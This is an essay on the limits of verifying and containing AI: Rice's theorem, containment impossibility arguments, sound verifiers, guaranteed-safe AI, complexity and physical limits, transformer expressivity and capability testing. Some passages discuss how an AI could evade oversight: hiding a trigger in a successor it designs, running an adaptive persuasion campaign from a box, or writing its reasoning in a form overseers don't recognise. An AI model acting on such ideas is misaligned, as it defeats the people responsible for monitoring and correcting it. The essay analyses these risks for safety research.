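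4. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker is always right.

Contrary defies a forecast about itself, much as Ismael's box does.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of the halting problem to almost any question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it squares every number it receives. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, someone could write a new program that takes a number y, runs M on w, ignores the result, and then outputs y². The new program squares every number if M stops on w, and otherwise never outputs anything. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. The same method works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

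Rice's theorem has limits that matter for safety. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. It also doesn't cover questions with a time limit, such as whether a program stops within a million steps, because anyone can find out by running the program for that many steps. And if every program in a group shares a property, no test is needed to tell whether a particular program in that group has it. For example, no program can send an email from a computer with no connection to anything else.

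### A program that does harm only if another one stops

In Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, the property in question is harm to people. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that a procedure, Harm(R, D), always correctly reports whether running program R on input D will harm anyone.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, in isolation so that T itself can't hurt anyone, and then carries out a harmful routine.
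3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful routine. If T never stops, HaltHarm never gets that far.
4. A correct report on whether HaltHarm does harm would therefore also reveal whether T stops on I.
5. No procedure can reveal this for every T and I, so the procedure Harm can't exist.

By their definition, people can contain a superintelligence only if they have a strategy that blocks it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy would need the impossible procedure. The requirement to let it run otherwise is essential, since people could prevent all harm by blocking everything. Alfonseca and colleagues mention total isolation but point out that it would mean giving up the system's benefits.

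To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, they assume that the system can run any program and can do at least one harmful thing. They consider this unavoidable for a machine that takes in the state of the world and helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change. In their view, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement) works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They conclude that any judgement about whether a machine is harmful will have, at best, a small but positive error rate.

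### All programs and one program

A month later, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safety impossible. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, no procedure can predict what every program will do, but anyone can predict what a program will do if it just prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Engineers have also proved that an operating system does what its designers intended. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, arguing that designers could build one without that ability because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

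The reply is right, but choosing one program isn't always enough. HaltHarm is a single program that takes T and I as inputs, and no procedure can determine what it will do for every T and I. An AI agent that writes and runs code for its users is similar, so the theorem can apply to a single product.

Designers can still limit what the code can reach. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it can run the harmful routine. If a barrier that no program can alter blocks that routine, every program behind the barrier is harmless in that respect, and Rice's theorem no longer applies. This works for a known danger such as sending money. It is much harder if the danger could come from anything a system tells people, since blocking that would also block most of the system's uses.

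Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with "busy beavers". Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify it for every number of states. In 2021 the best known five-state machine, discovered in 1989, stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that about 40 others would run forever. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 and confirmed that the 1989 machine is the five-state busy beaver. People can therefore answer hard questions about particular programs without a general method, but this answer took 35 years, for machines far simpler than any AI system.

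### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

A sound verifier never certifies an unsafe system, but it may fail to certify a safe one. Turing's and Rice's theorems don't rule out such a verifier, because they concern procedures that must give a correct yes or no in every case. A verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound but useless. The practical question is how many safe systems a useful verifier must fail to certify.

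One widely used method, interval bound propagation, follows a range of possible values through a neural network instead of a single value. The bounds it gives can be loose even for a very simple calculation. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x + 0.6 is always 0.6, but the method treats the two copies of x as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, so it can establish only that the answer is at least −0.4. Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces raises this bound to 0.5, because the two copies then differ by at most 0.1 within each piece. But splitting every input this way takes 100 pieces for two inputs and 10^100 for a hundred.

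Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, tried this method on a small network with 2 inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The verifier certified a box that covered 49 per cent of this region, but returned "inconclusive" for one that covered 64 per cent. For the whole region, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. Because the verifier is sound, it returns "inconclusive" when it can't prove that a box meets the target. For so small a network, splitting the region further or using an exact method might still determine whether the rest meets the target.

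Agarwal argues that no verifier can at once be sound, certify every safe system, and always finish in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. The table shows which of these properties existing methods lack.

| What the method gives up | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou | The time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network |
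| Certifying every safe system | Interval bound propagation | Some safe systems get no certificate, and a certificate covers only a stated range of inputs |
| Never certifying an unsafe system | Benchmarks, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, ratings learned from people's preferences | An unsafe system can pass |

Part of the argument assumes that the verifier has access only to a system's answers. In Agarwal's main example, a system answers 1 to any number above a threshold θ and 0 to any other, and it is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06, but someone who can open the program can read θ. Interval bound propagation also uses a network's weights, so this part of the argument doesn't limit it. The other part, about how much calculation an exact check needs, does apply to verifiers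 that use the weights.

Soundness can also make a verifier harder to learn. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies programs that learn to check the written reasoning of language models. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate checkers is correct and the learner must find it from experience. If the learner follows the majority, every mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidates, so it makes at most about 10 mistakes. A learner that must never wrongly approve anything has to refuse whenever any remaining candidate would refuse, and a mistaken refusal may rule out only that candidate. In the worst case it makes 999 mistakes, all of them refusals of sound reasoning.

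Designers can reduce these drawbacks by making systems easier to check. CSER points out that experts in formal verification already write programs this way. A verifier doesn't need to recognise every safe system, as long as designers can build a useful system that it does recognise as safe.

### Building systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building the proof into the design. Designers would start with a few components that they have proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to verify it. This would give them an infinite set of possible systems, each with a proof that it has the property.

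The main example is the property of always halting. A feed-forward network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, each of which takes a fixed amount of calculation, so it always halts, and adding more layers doesn't change that. If its input is L bits long, every question about its answers is decidable, because people could in principle try all 2^L inputs. But 300 bits, or about 37 characters of plain text, already allow 2 × 10^90 inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

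Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A "judge function" checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default, so the combined system's output always passes the check, whatever the network does. For example, a function that limits a network's confidence score to between 0 and 1 guarantees that the score can serve as a probability.

Loops can undo the guarantee, because a language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never produce one. Developers therefore limit the number of tokens. An AI agent runs the model inside a second loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the agent into one of about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine one by one.

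Halting is an unusually convenient property because a chain of parts that each halt will also halt. Many kinds of safety don't carry over from the parts to the whole. For example, deleting either of two backup copies is harmless, but deleting both is not. A judge that looks at each action separately could approve both deletions. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) similarly argues that individually aligned systems can behave badly as a group.

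The judge also has to recognise harm, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty. They claim only that when a system halts, people can answer questions about its safety by calculation, not that halting makes it safe. Most real networks already halt, so undecidability was never the obstacle for them.

### Whether a designer needs a guarantee about every finite system

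The mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. First-order logic is a formal language with words such as "every", "some" and "not". His theorem shows that restricting a problem to finite structures doesn't always make it decidable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses the theorem against the proposal of Melo and colleagues.

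The proof again relies on the halting problem. A program's run can be written as a grid in which each row shows the program's memory at one moment. A statement in first-order logic can describe the first row, how each row follows from the one before, and a final row in which the program has stopped. A finite grid can fit this description only if the program stops. If the program runs forever, "no grid fits this description" is true in every finite structure. Someone with a procedure for listing all such truths could determine whether any program stops by running it while searching the list, because eventually either the program would stop or the statement would appear.

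Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can decide whether one fixed machine is safe, but that no procedure can decide whether a safety property holds on all possible finite hardware. Designers usually need to verify only a fixed machine. For example, the makers of a medical device with a fixed amount of memory have to verify that device, and if they later add memory, they can verify the new version. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also doesn't rule out every universal proof. Programmers have proved that certain sorting programs correctly sort lists of any finite length.

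Gumbau Mezquita replies that a general AI would rewrite itself, so certifying its current version as safe wouldn't show that later versions are safe. He considers a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next and, in at least one case, turns a safe program into an unsafe one. He shows that, under some technical conditions, Rice's theorem then applies to the question of whether the next rewrite will leave a program's safety status unchanged, so no procedure can answer it for every program. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

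The theorem holds, but that inference makes the mistake CSER identified, because it treats the lack of a general procedure as a lack of proof in every case. Suppose a program rewrites itself every night and gives different scores the next day, but every version must pass its scores through the same filter, which caps them at 1 and which the rewriting can't change. The program's behaviour never settles down, yet one short proof shows that no version will ever give a score above 1. Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict the permitted changes, though this would limit self-improvement. Designers could also make the system pause after each rewrite until a checker has approved the new version, so that it doesn't act before it has been verified.

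He also rejects the idea of having one AI supervise another. A supervisor much weaker than the system it watches can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, and may miss harm elsewhere. If the supervisor were strong enough to inspect all of it, it would be a general AI too and would need its own supervisor, so adding more supervisors always leaves the last one unverified.

This regress can end if the supervisor doesn't have to work out the system's behaviour for itself. With proof-carrying code, the system must supply a proof that an action is safe before taking it. Finding the proof may require great intelligence, but checking it means only confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. A short, fixed program can do that, and people can verify that program once. Gumbau Mezquita lists proof-carrying code as a possible method of containment. However, the system can't take a safe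 action if the proof is too complex for the checker to accept.

### How hard it is to check one finite system

Checking a single finite system is possible in principle but may take far too long. Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula. But 300 units can have up to 2^300 such combinations, and an exact solver has to rule out every one that could break a safety limit.

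In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input that causes it. But a method that always found violations quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved this.

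In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves a similar result by building an AI policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a logical formula. The policy acts safely if its input makes the formula true and harmfully otherwise. It is perfectly safe only if every possible input makes the formula true, and nobody knows a fast way to check that for all formulas.

Yao extends this to policies that may sometimes fail, but only if the tolerated failure rate is lower than the smallest nonzero rate the policy could have. If all inputs are equally likely, that smallest rate is one in 2^30, or about one in a billion, for 30-bit inputs and about one in 10^30 for 100-bit inputs. The theorem therefore covers a smaller range of failure rates as inputs get longer. Yao thinks society will demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion from powerful systems and that this falls within the theorem's range for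 any sufficiently complex one. But for a system with 100-bit inputs, one in a billion is far above that range, so the theorem doesn't show that checking this requirement is intractable.

These worst-case results show that at least some networks are hard to check, not that typical ones are. Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a capable AI with the wrong goals would seek out the rare situations in which safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs, but the theorems concern the worst networks, and an AI doesn't make its network harder to verify by looking for unusual situations.

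Someone might make a network hard to verify on purpose. Yao describes a policy with a hidden trigger that is as hard to find as a cryptographic key. People who check their own work have little reason to build such a policy, but an AI that designs its successor might have one. A sound verifier would still offer some protection, because it would refuse to certify a design it couldn't analyse. The developers would then have to accept the refusal, even if the design performed better than any they could verify.

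Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are even harder to verify. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of determining whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one input. The problem is undecidable for encoders as theorists usually define them. It becomes decidable when the encoder's numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do on real computers, but solving it can still take exponential time or longer.

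Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found that verification is even harder for a simplified transformer in which each attention step picks out a single earlier or later position. A small transformer of this kind can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows slowly with the transformer's size, and the shortest input it accepts can be at least that long. For N = 8, this is about 10^77 symbols. Under standard assumptions, no procedure can decide in less than doubly exponential time whether such a transformer accepts at least one input.

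Real language models accept inputs only up to a fixed length, so nobody could give one a text of 10^77 symbols. Agarwal notes that this limit and the models' fixed precision also prevent them from running every possible program, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. There are still far too many permitted inputs to test one by one. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial progress in verifying feed-forward networks, which have an annual verification competition, but say that transformers remain largely out of reach. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't hold very large counters and may therefore be easier to verify. Großmann also cites proofs that filtering a model's inputs or outputs for harm can be computationally intractable in some settings.

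### Guaranteed-safe AI and the model of the world

Even a complete analysis of a network establishes only which outputs it can produce, not what those outputs will do to people. The guaranteed-safe-AI programme, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, aims to cover the effects as well. It has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
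- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

Rice's theorem does not prevent a verifier from accepting only AI systems that it can prove have a required property, because the verifier can reject any system for which it finds no proof. A bigger problem, as with proofs about aircraft software, is that the description the proof relies on may be wrong.

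Sceptics doubt that anyone can specify a good enough world model for a general system. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target. As far as anyone knows at the time, the work is harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same knowledge could now help someone do harm. The developers couldn't have included the pathogen in their world model, because it didn't exist yet. Some guarantees are narrower and cover only a stated range of inputs. Even for these, Agarwal considers ensuring that the range includes everything the system will meet in use harder than the verification itself.

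A world model doesn't have to be complete, however, if its errors are all on the side of caution. For a robot in a safety cage, engineers need to know only the arm's reach and strength and the strength of the bars, and can assume that the arm always moves in the worst possible way. The same approach could work wherever harm has to pass through a few physical channels whose limits people can measure, such as a cable with a maximum current or a pump with a maximum dose.

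Verifying a system against a cautious model is much less promising if the system gives advice, because its effects depend on what people do with the advice. A cautious model would have to allow for almost any human action, and no useful adviser could pass verification on those terms. Designers could restrict the system to answers that a machine can check without a model of human behaviour, such as proofs of stated theorems. But this would exclude most of the questions about epidemics, poverty and climate change that Alfonseca and colleagues expect people to ask a superintelligence.

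## Whether physics, chaos or computational hardness cap what AI can do

Engineers can bound what a robot's arm might do because they know its reach and strength. For a system whose abilities nobody has measured, an upper bound would have to come from facts about what no system could do, however intelligent. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw. We know without any testing that a superintelligence that kept to the rules could not beat a careful ten-year-old.

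### Excluded results and excluded methods

Similarly, no series of chemical reactions, however ingenious, will turn lead into gold. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines whether it is lead or gold, and chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around the nucleus without changing the nucleus itself.

The usual objection is that earlier generations were often wrong about what was impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of, and within about 30 years astronomers were working it out from starlight. Experts on computing have made similar mistakes. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his informal proofs and check them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding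 the proofs itself.

Comte and Fortnow judged by the methods they knew. The chemist's exclusion is safer because it rests on a well-tested account of everything a chemical reaction can do. But it covers only chemical reactions, and physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators, which can change nuclei. The tic-tac-toe bound has the same weakness, since a superintelligence could pay the child to lose. Limits of this kind are reliable only when people know which methods a system can use.

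### Energy and speed

Physics also limits computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature. AI Impacts cites an estimate that, at this minimum, the energy a human brain uses could power 10^22 to 10^23 operations a second. Estimates of how many the brain actually performs, based on the number of synapses and how often neurons fire, range from 10^12 to 10^17. If those estimates are right, the physical limit is at least 100,000 times higher than what the brain does.

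The limit is looser still for computers. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each, so by the same estimate it could perform at least 5 × 10^29 operations a second. A million chips each performing 10^16 operations a second would reach only one fifty-millionth of that. Hans Bremermann and Seth Lloyd derived even higher limits from the mass and energy of the computer itself.

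A tight limit on operations still wouldn't bound what a system can achieve unless someone also knew how many operations each task requires.

### How far ahead anyone can predict a pinball

Chaos limits prediction much more tightly. In a chaotic system, two states that are almost identical at first move apart exponentially. If a forecaster measures the starting state with an error δ, the error after a time t is about

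δ × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate:

δ × e^(λT) = Δ

λT = ln(Δ/δ)

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the prediction horizon that, as Ganguly argues, an agent can't always calculate for itself.

Suppose a pinball bounces between round bumpers and each bounce multiplies any error in its position by ten. Then λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per bounce. A player who can tolerate an error of 1 centimetre, and whose camera is accurate to 0.1 millimetres, can predict

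T = ln(100) / ln(10) = 2 bounces

A camera a million times better would be accurate to roughly the width of an atom, and would allow

T = ln(100,000,000) / ln(10) = 8 bounces

Measuring the position a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only six bounces. Greater intelligence helps only if it leads to better measurements, because even a perfect calculation starts from the measured position.

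How much chaos limits prediction depends on how quickly errors grow. AI Impacts says that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about ten days ahead. In the Earth's mantle, errors probably take at least 100,000 years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so chaos there doesn't restrict forecasts on a human timescale. In chaotic groups of neurons, errors typically grow that much in less than a second. AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second, wherever the brain is chaotic. The formula gives a slightly longer time. A copy accurate to one part in a million would keep matching for about 14 times as long as errors take to grow by a factor of e, which is still only seconds.

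### Whether unpredictability limits skill

AI Impacts argues that chaos therefore caps some skills. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so AI can't do better. Chess engines have shown that there is a lot of room to improve on human play. No person or AI can plan several bounces ahead in pinball, so the limit on skill there is low. The argument also rules out some imagined disasters. In one, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, and the resulting chain of events ends with factories building weapons for the AI. Nobody could plan that, because some step would depend on a chaotic process. Nor could a superintelligence find the perfect way to manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulated copy of them, if the copy soon stopped behaving like the original.

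Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument, which AI Impacts summarises. They think intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that long-term goals depend more on rules of thumb. Their evidence is that doctors, lawyers and economists in Sweden score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve longer-term goals. If they are right, an AI running a company might do no better than a human chief executive who uses AI advisers for short-term tasks.

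The Swedish data only weakly support this. AI Impacts suggests that chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, that trade off against intelligence. The data also cover only humans, so they give little indication of what a far more intelligent system would gain. Good rules of thumb are difficult to find and apply, and a more intelligent system might have better ones. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller gains where chaos is strong, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

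### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

A deeper objection is that skill doesn't always require prediction. Expert pinball players trap the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. They rarely need to know where it will be eight bounces later. AI Impacts also grants that an AI could outplay people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

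The formula shows why frequent correction works. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce, using a camera accurate to 0.1 millimetres. The error would grow to 1 millimetre with each bounce, and each nudge would bring it back to 0.1 millimetres, so it would never reach 1 centimetre. The prediction horizon would still be two bounces, but the machine would need to predict only one bounce ahead. If it could correct the ball only after every third bounce, the error would reach 10 centimetres and the machine would lose control.

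Fast, strong control can therefore make up for poor prediction. Fusion reactors hold turbulent plasma in place by adjusting magnetic fields thousands of times a second, without forecasting far ahead how the plasma will move. The weather is harder to control because it is so large and people can influence it only weakly. AI Impacts notes that people can affect it by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require new adjustments every day as uncertainty grew.

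A persuasive system can also correct its approach during a conversation. It doesn't need a copy of someone's brain if it can see how they respond to each message and choose the next one accordingly. Chaos may prevent a system from picking a single remark that will lead to a catastrophe months later, but it doesn't prevent a campaign in which the system keeps observing people and adjusting. For containing a system, then, its access to feedback matters more than its ability to make long forecasts.

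Ganguly suggests that language models drift off course in long chains of reasoning because errors accumulate as they do in chaotic systems, though he offers this as an illustration, not a finding. Here too, a system can correct its errors as it goes. For example, a mathematical proof can run to thousands of steps without accumulating errors if a program checks each step.

### Hardness that nobody had proved

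A proof that a task requires more steps than any computer could perform sets a limit on what an AI system can do. For most important problems, however, the limit is a conjecture, inferred from many people's failure to find a faster method. In October 2026, AI systems refuted several of these conjectures.

Two of them concerned everyday calculations. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points, and textbook methods take about n³ steps. For decades nobody had lowered either exponent, and researchers had built a theory on the hypotheses that nobody could. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 and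 n^2.9995 steps. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the key algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Claude later verified the main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The improvement has little practical value, because for a million numbers n^1.9992 is only about 1 per cent smaller than n². But the way the hypotheses were refuted shows that dozens of conjectured limits can fail together. Researchers had shown that a faster method for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also give faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, and many came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems of its kind. When Claude found a faster method for a version of it, the same results meant that 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems could be solved faster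 too.

Theorists had proved some limits for these problems, and those still hold. For example, a program that can only add distances and take the smaller of two needs about n³ operations to find all the shortest paths. Like the chemist's rule about gold, this limit covers only some of the available methods. The new algorithm avoids it by converting the problem into one about counting triangles and solving that with multiplication.

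Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations of a better-known conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of determining whether any setting of n on/off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. According to the hypothesis, the time this takes in the worst case grows exponentially with n. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). The divisor √log n grows slowly, from about 2.6 for a thousand switches to 3.7 for a million. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method that people use in practice.

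Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, but experts never unanimously supported it. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ramamohan Paturi, one of the two people who proposed it, says the result surprised him. Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, says he felt vindicated.

### Hardness that researchers have proved

A proved limit can't fail in this way, as long as the system uses only the methods it covers. The most striking new one concerns multiplying matrices (square grids of numbers), which takes up most of the computing in a neural network. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices requires about n³ arithmetic operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and decades of further work brought it to about 2.37. The only known lower limit on the exponent was 2, because the answer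 contains n² numbers, and Alman and Li (2026) noted that researchers often conjectured that 2 was the true value.

The true exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In October an OpenAI model showed that methods can come arbitrarily close to it, and in November it proved that none can go below it. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, outlines the proof, which depends on a different task, checking lists for repeated entries. If the exponent were below 9/4, people could combine the circuits that check many separate lists into one circuit smaller than the task allows.

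*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, states that multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million. The textbook method uses a trillion multiplications, so no intelligence could reduce their number by a factor of more than 2,000.

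This is an upper bound on every possible system, but it leaves a lot of room. It applies only to exact answers for arbitrary matrices, computed with the four basic arithmetic operations. A system could do better if an approximate answer were good enough, if most of the entries were zero, or if it found a way to think that required fewer matrix multiplications.

Proved limits on unrestricted computation are much weaker. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, while reading the 9/4 proof, noticed that it also shows a limit for general circuits. Any circuit of ordinary logic gates that checks a list of length n for repeats needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. Researchers had sought such a result since the early 1970s, because the best earlier limits for general circuits on comparable problems grew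 only in proportion to n. The new limit is barely higher than the number of gates a circuit needs just to read the list.

Stronger limits exist for narrower kinds of computation. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about formulas built by addition and multiplication. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the example of the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a matrix. Their definitions are almost identical, and there is a fast way to compute the determinant, but the theorem implies that there is no fast general way to compute the permanent using arithmetic alone.

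Quantum computers also have proven limits. Earlier in November, an AI system proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), the conjecture implies that quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones only on problems with some special structure, when speed is measured by how often the computer consults its input. An AI with a quantum computer would therefore not gain an enormous advantage on every task.

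### P versus NP

None of these results settles whether P = NP, the most famous question about computational hardness. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. If P = NP, finding solutions is never much harder than checking them. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on 3 December, Fortnow says the question is still open. He believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson, who also believes P ≠ NP, said in November that for the first time he felt a proof might not be far away.

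A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no fast method solves every case of certain problems. This would limit AI less than it might seem to, because the cases people care about may be easier and a nearly perfect solution is often good enough. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, an example of the travelling salesman problem. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within 0.01% of the best. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. Most of the difficulty lay in this proof, which a delivery company wouldn't need.

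For some problems, even nearly perfect solutions are hard to find in the worst case. In October an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson explains that this implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard. So if P ≠ NP, no fast method can always do better. But this concerns only the worst cases, and Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while existing programs work well on the problems people want to solve. By November he was running out of real-world examples, other than breaking codes, that would still need P = NP.

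Codes are the exception because their designers choose problems that are hard in almost every case. This makes cryptography the most useful limit that hardness places on capability. If a bank's system accepts only orders with a valid digital signature, and nobody can forge a signature without a secret key, then even a superintelligence can't forge an order without that key. It might still steal the key or deceive someone who has it. Nobody has proved that forging signatures is hard, and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, since it would show only that the worst cases are hard. The security of most codes therefore rests on conjectures, and in October AI models overturned several long-standing conjectures about other problems. Aaronson has heard that AI companies have quietly begun to test whether their newest models can break important cryptographic systems.

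### What a transformer can do in one pass

People who know a little about how a system works can look for limits in its design. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to choose each token. Each layer can do a great deal of work in parallel, but the number of sequential steps per token doesn't depend on the question's length.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰, provided the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length and some gates can take a majority vote. It includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, but probably not tracking the order of five cards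 through an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements. Nobody has proved that this last task lies outside TC⁰, so the limit is partly conjectural.

The bound is also loose for inputs of realistic length. A network could combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing a million rearrangements in 20 rounds. If each round needed two layers, a 40-layer network could in principle do the whole task in one pass.

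Step-by-step reasoning removes most of the limit. When a model writes down the order of the cards after each rearrangement, it can continue from what it wrote, and every token adds another pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that, with a suitable transformer design, a model can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length. A model that can run programs doesn't need to write out the steps, and the limits on such a system are those of computers in general.

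The limit on a single pass is still useful to people who read a model's reasoning. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the model's layers can perform, the model has to work through it in text, where people might notice it. They could still miss it if the model wrote its working in a form they didn't recognise. The model would no longer need the text if developers let it feed its internal numbers back into itself.

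## Whether tests can show that a system lacks an ability

The limits set by physics and mathematics are too loose to be of much use in bounding what any particular AI system can do. A developer who wants to show that a model can't break into well-defended computers therefore has to rely mainly on tests. A model that fails them may lack the ability, but it may also not have tried, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way or missed the inputs on which it succeeds.

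### What a failed test leaves open

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way of telling whether they have drawn out a model's best performance.

The main example is a test of buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of them in the original version of the test. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and works through a task. With the new scaffold, the model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times, so treating the original score as a limit would have understated the model's ability on this test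 by a factor of 20.

Testing the component skills of a dangerous task separately doesn't show that a model can't do the whole task. Models can learn from material in their prompts, so one that narrowly fails at every component might learn what it lacks while doing the task.

How much a missed ability matters depends on who could use it. To guard against misuse by people, testers only have to find the abilities that attackers could find. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible in principle if the testers have better access and more skill than the attackers. But a system acting on its own might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

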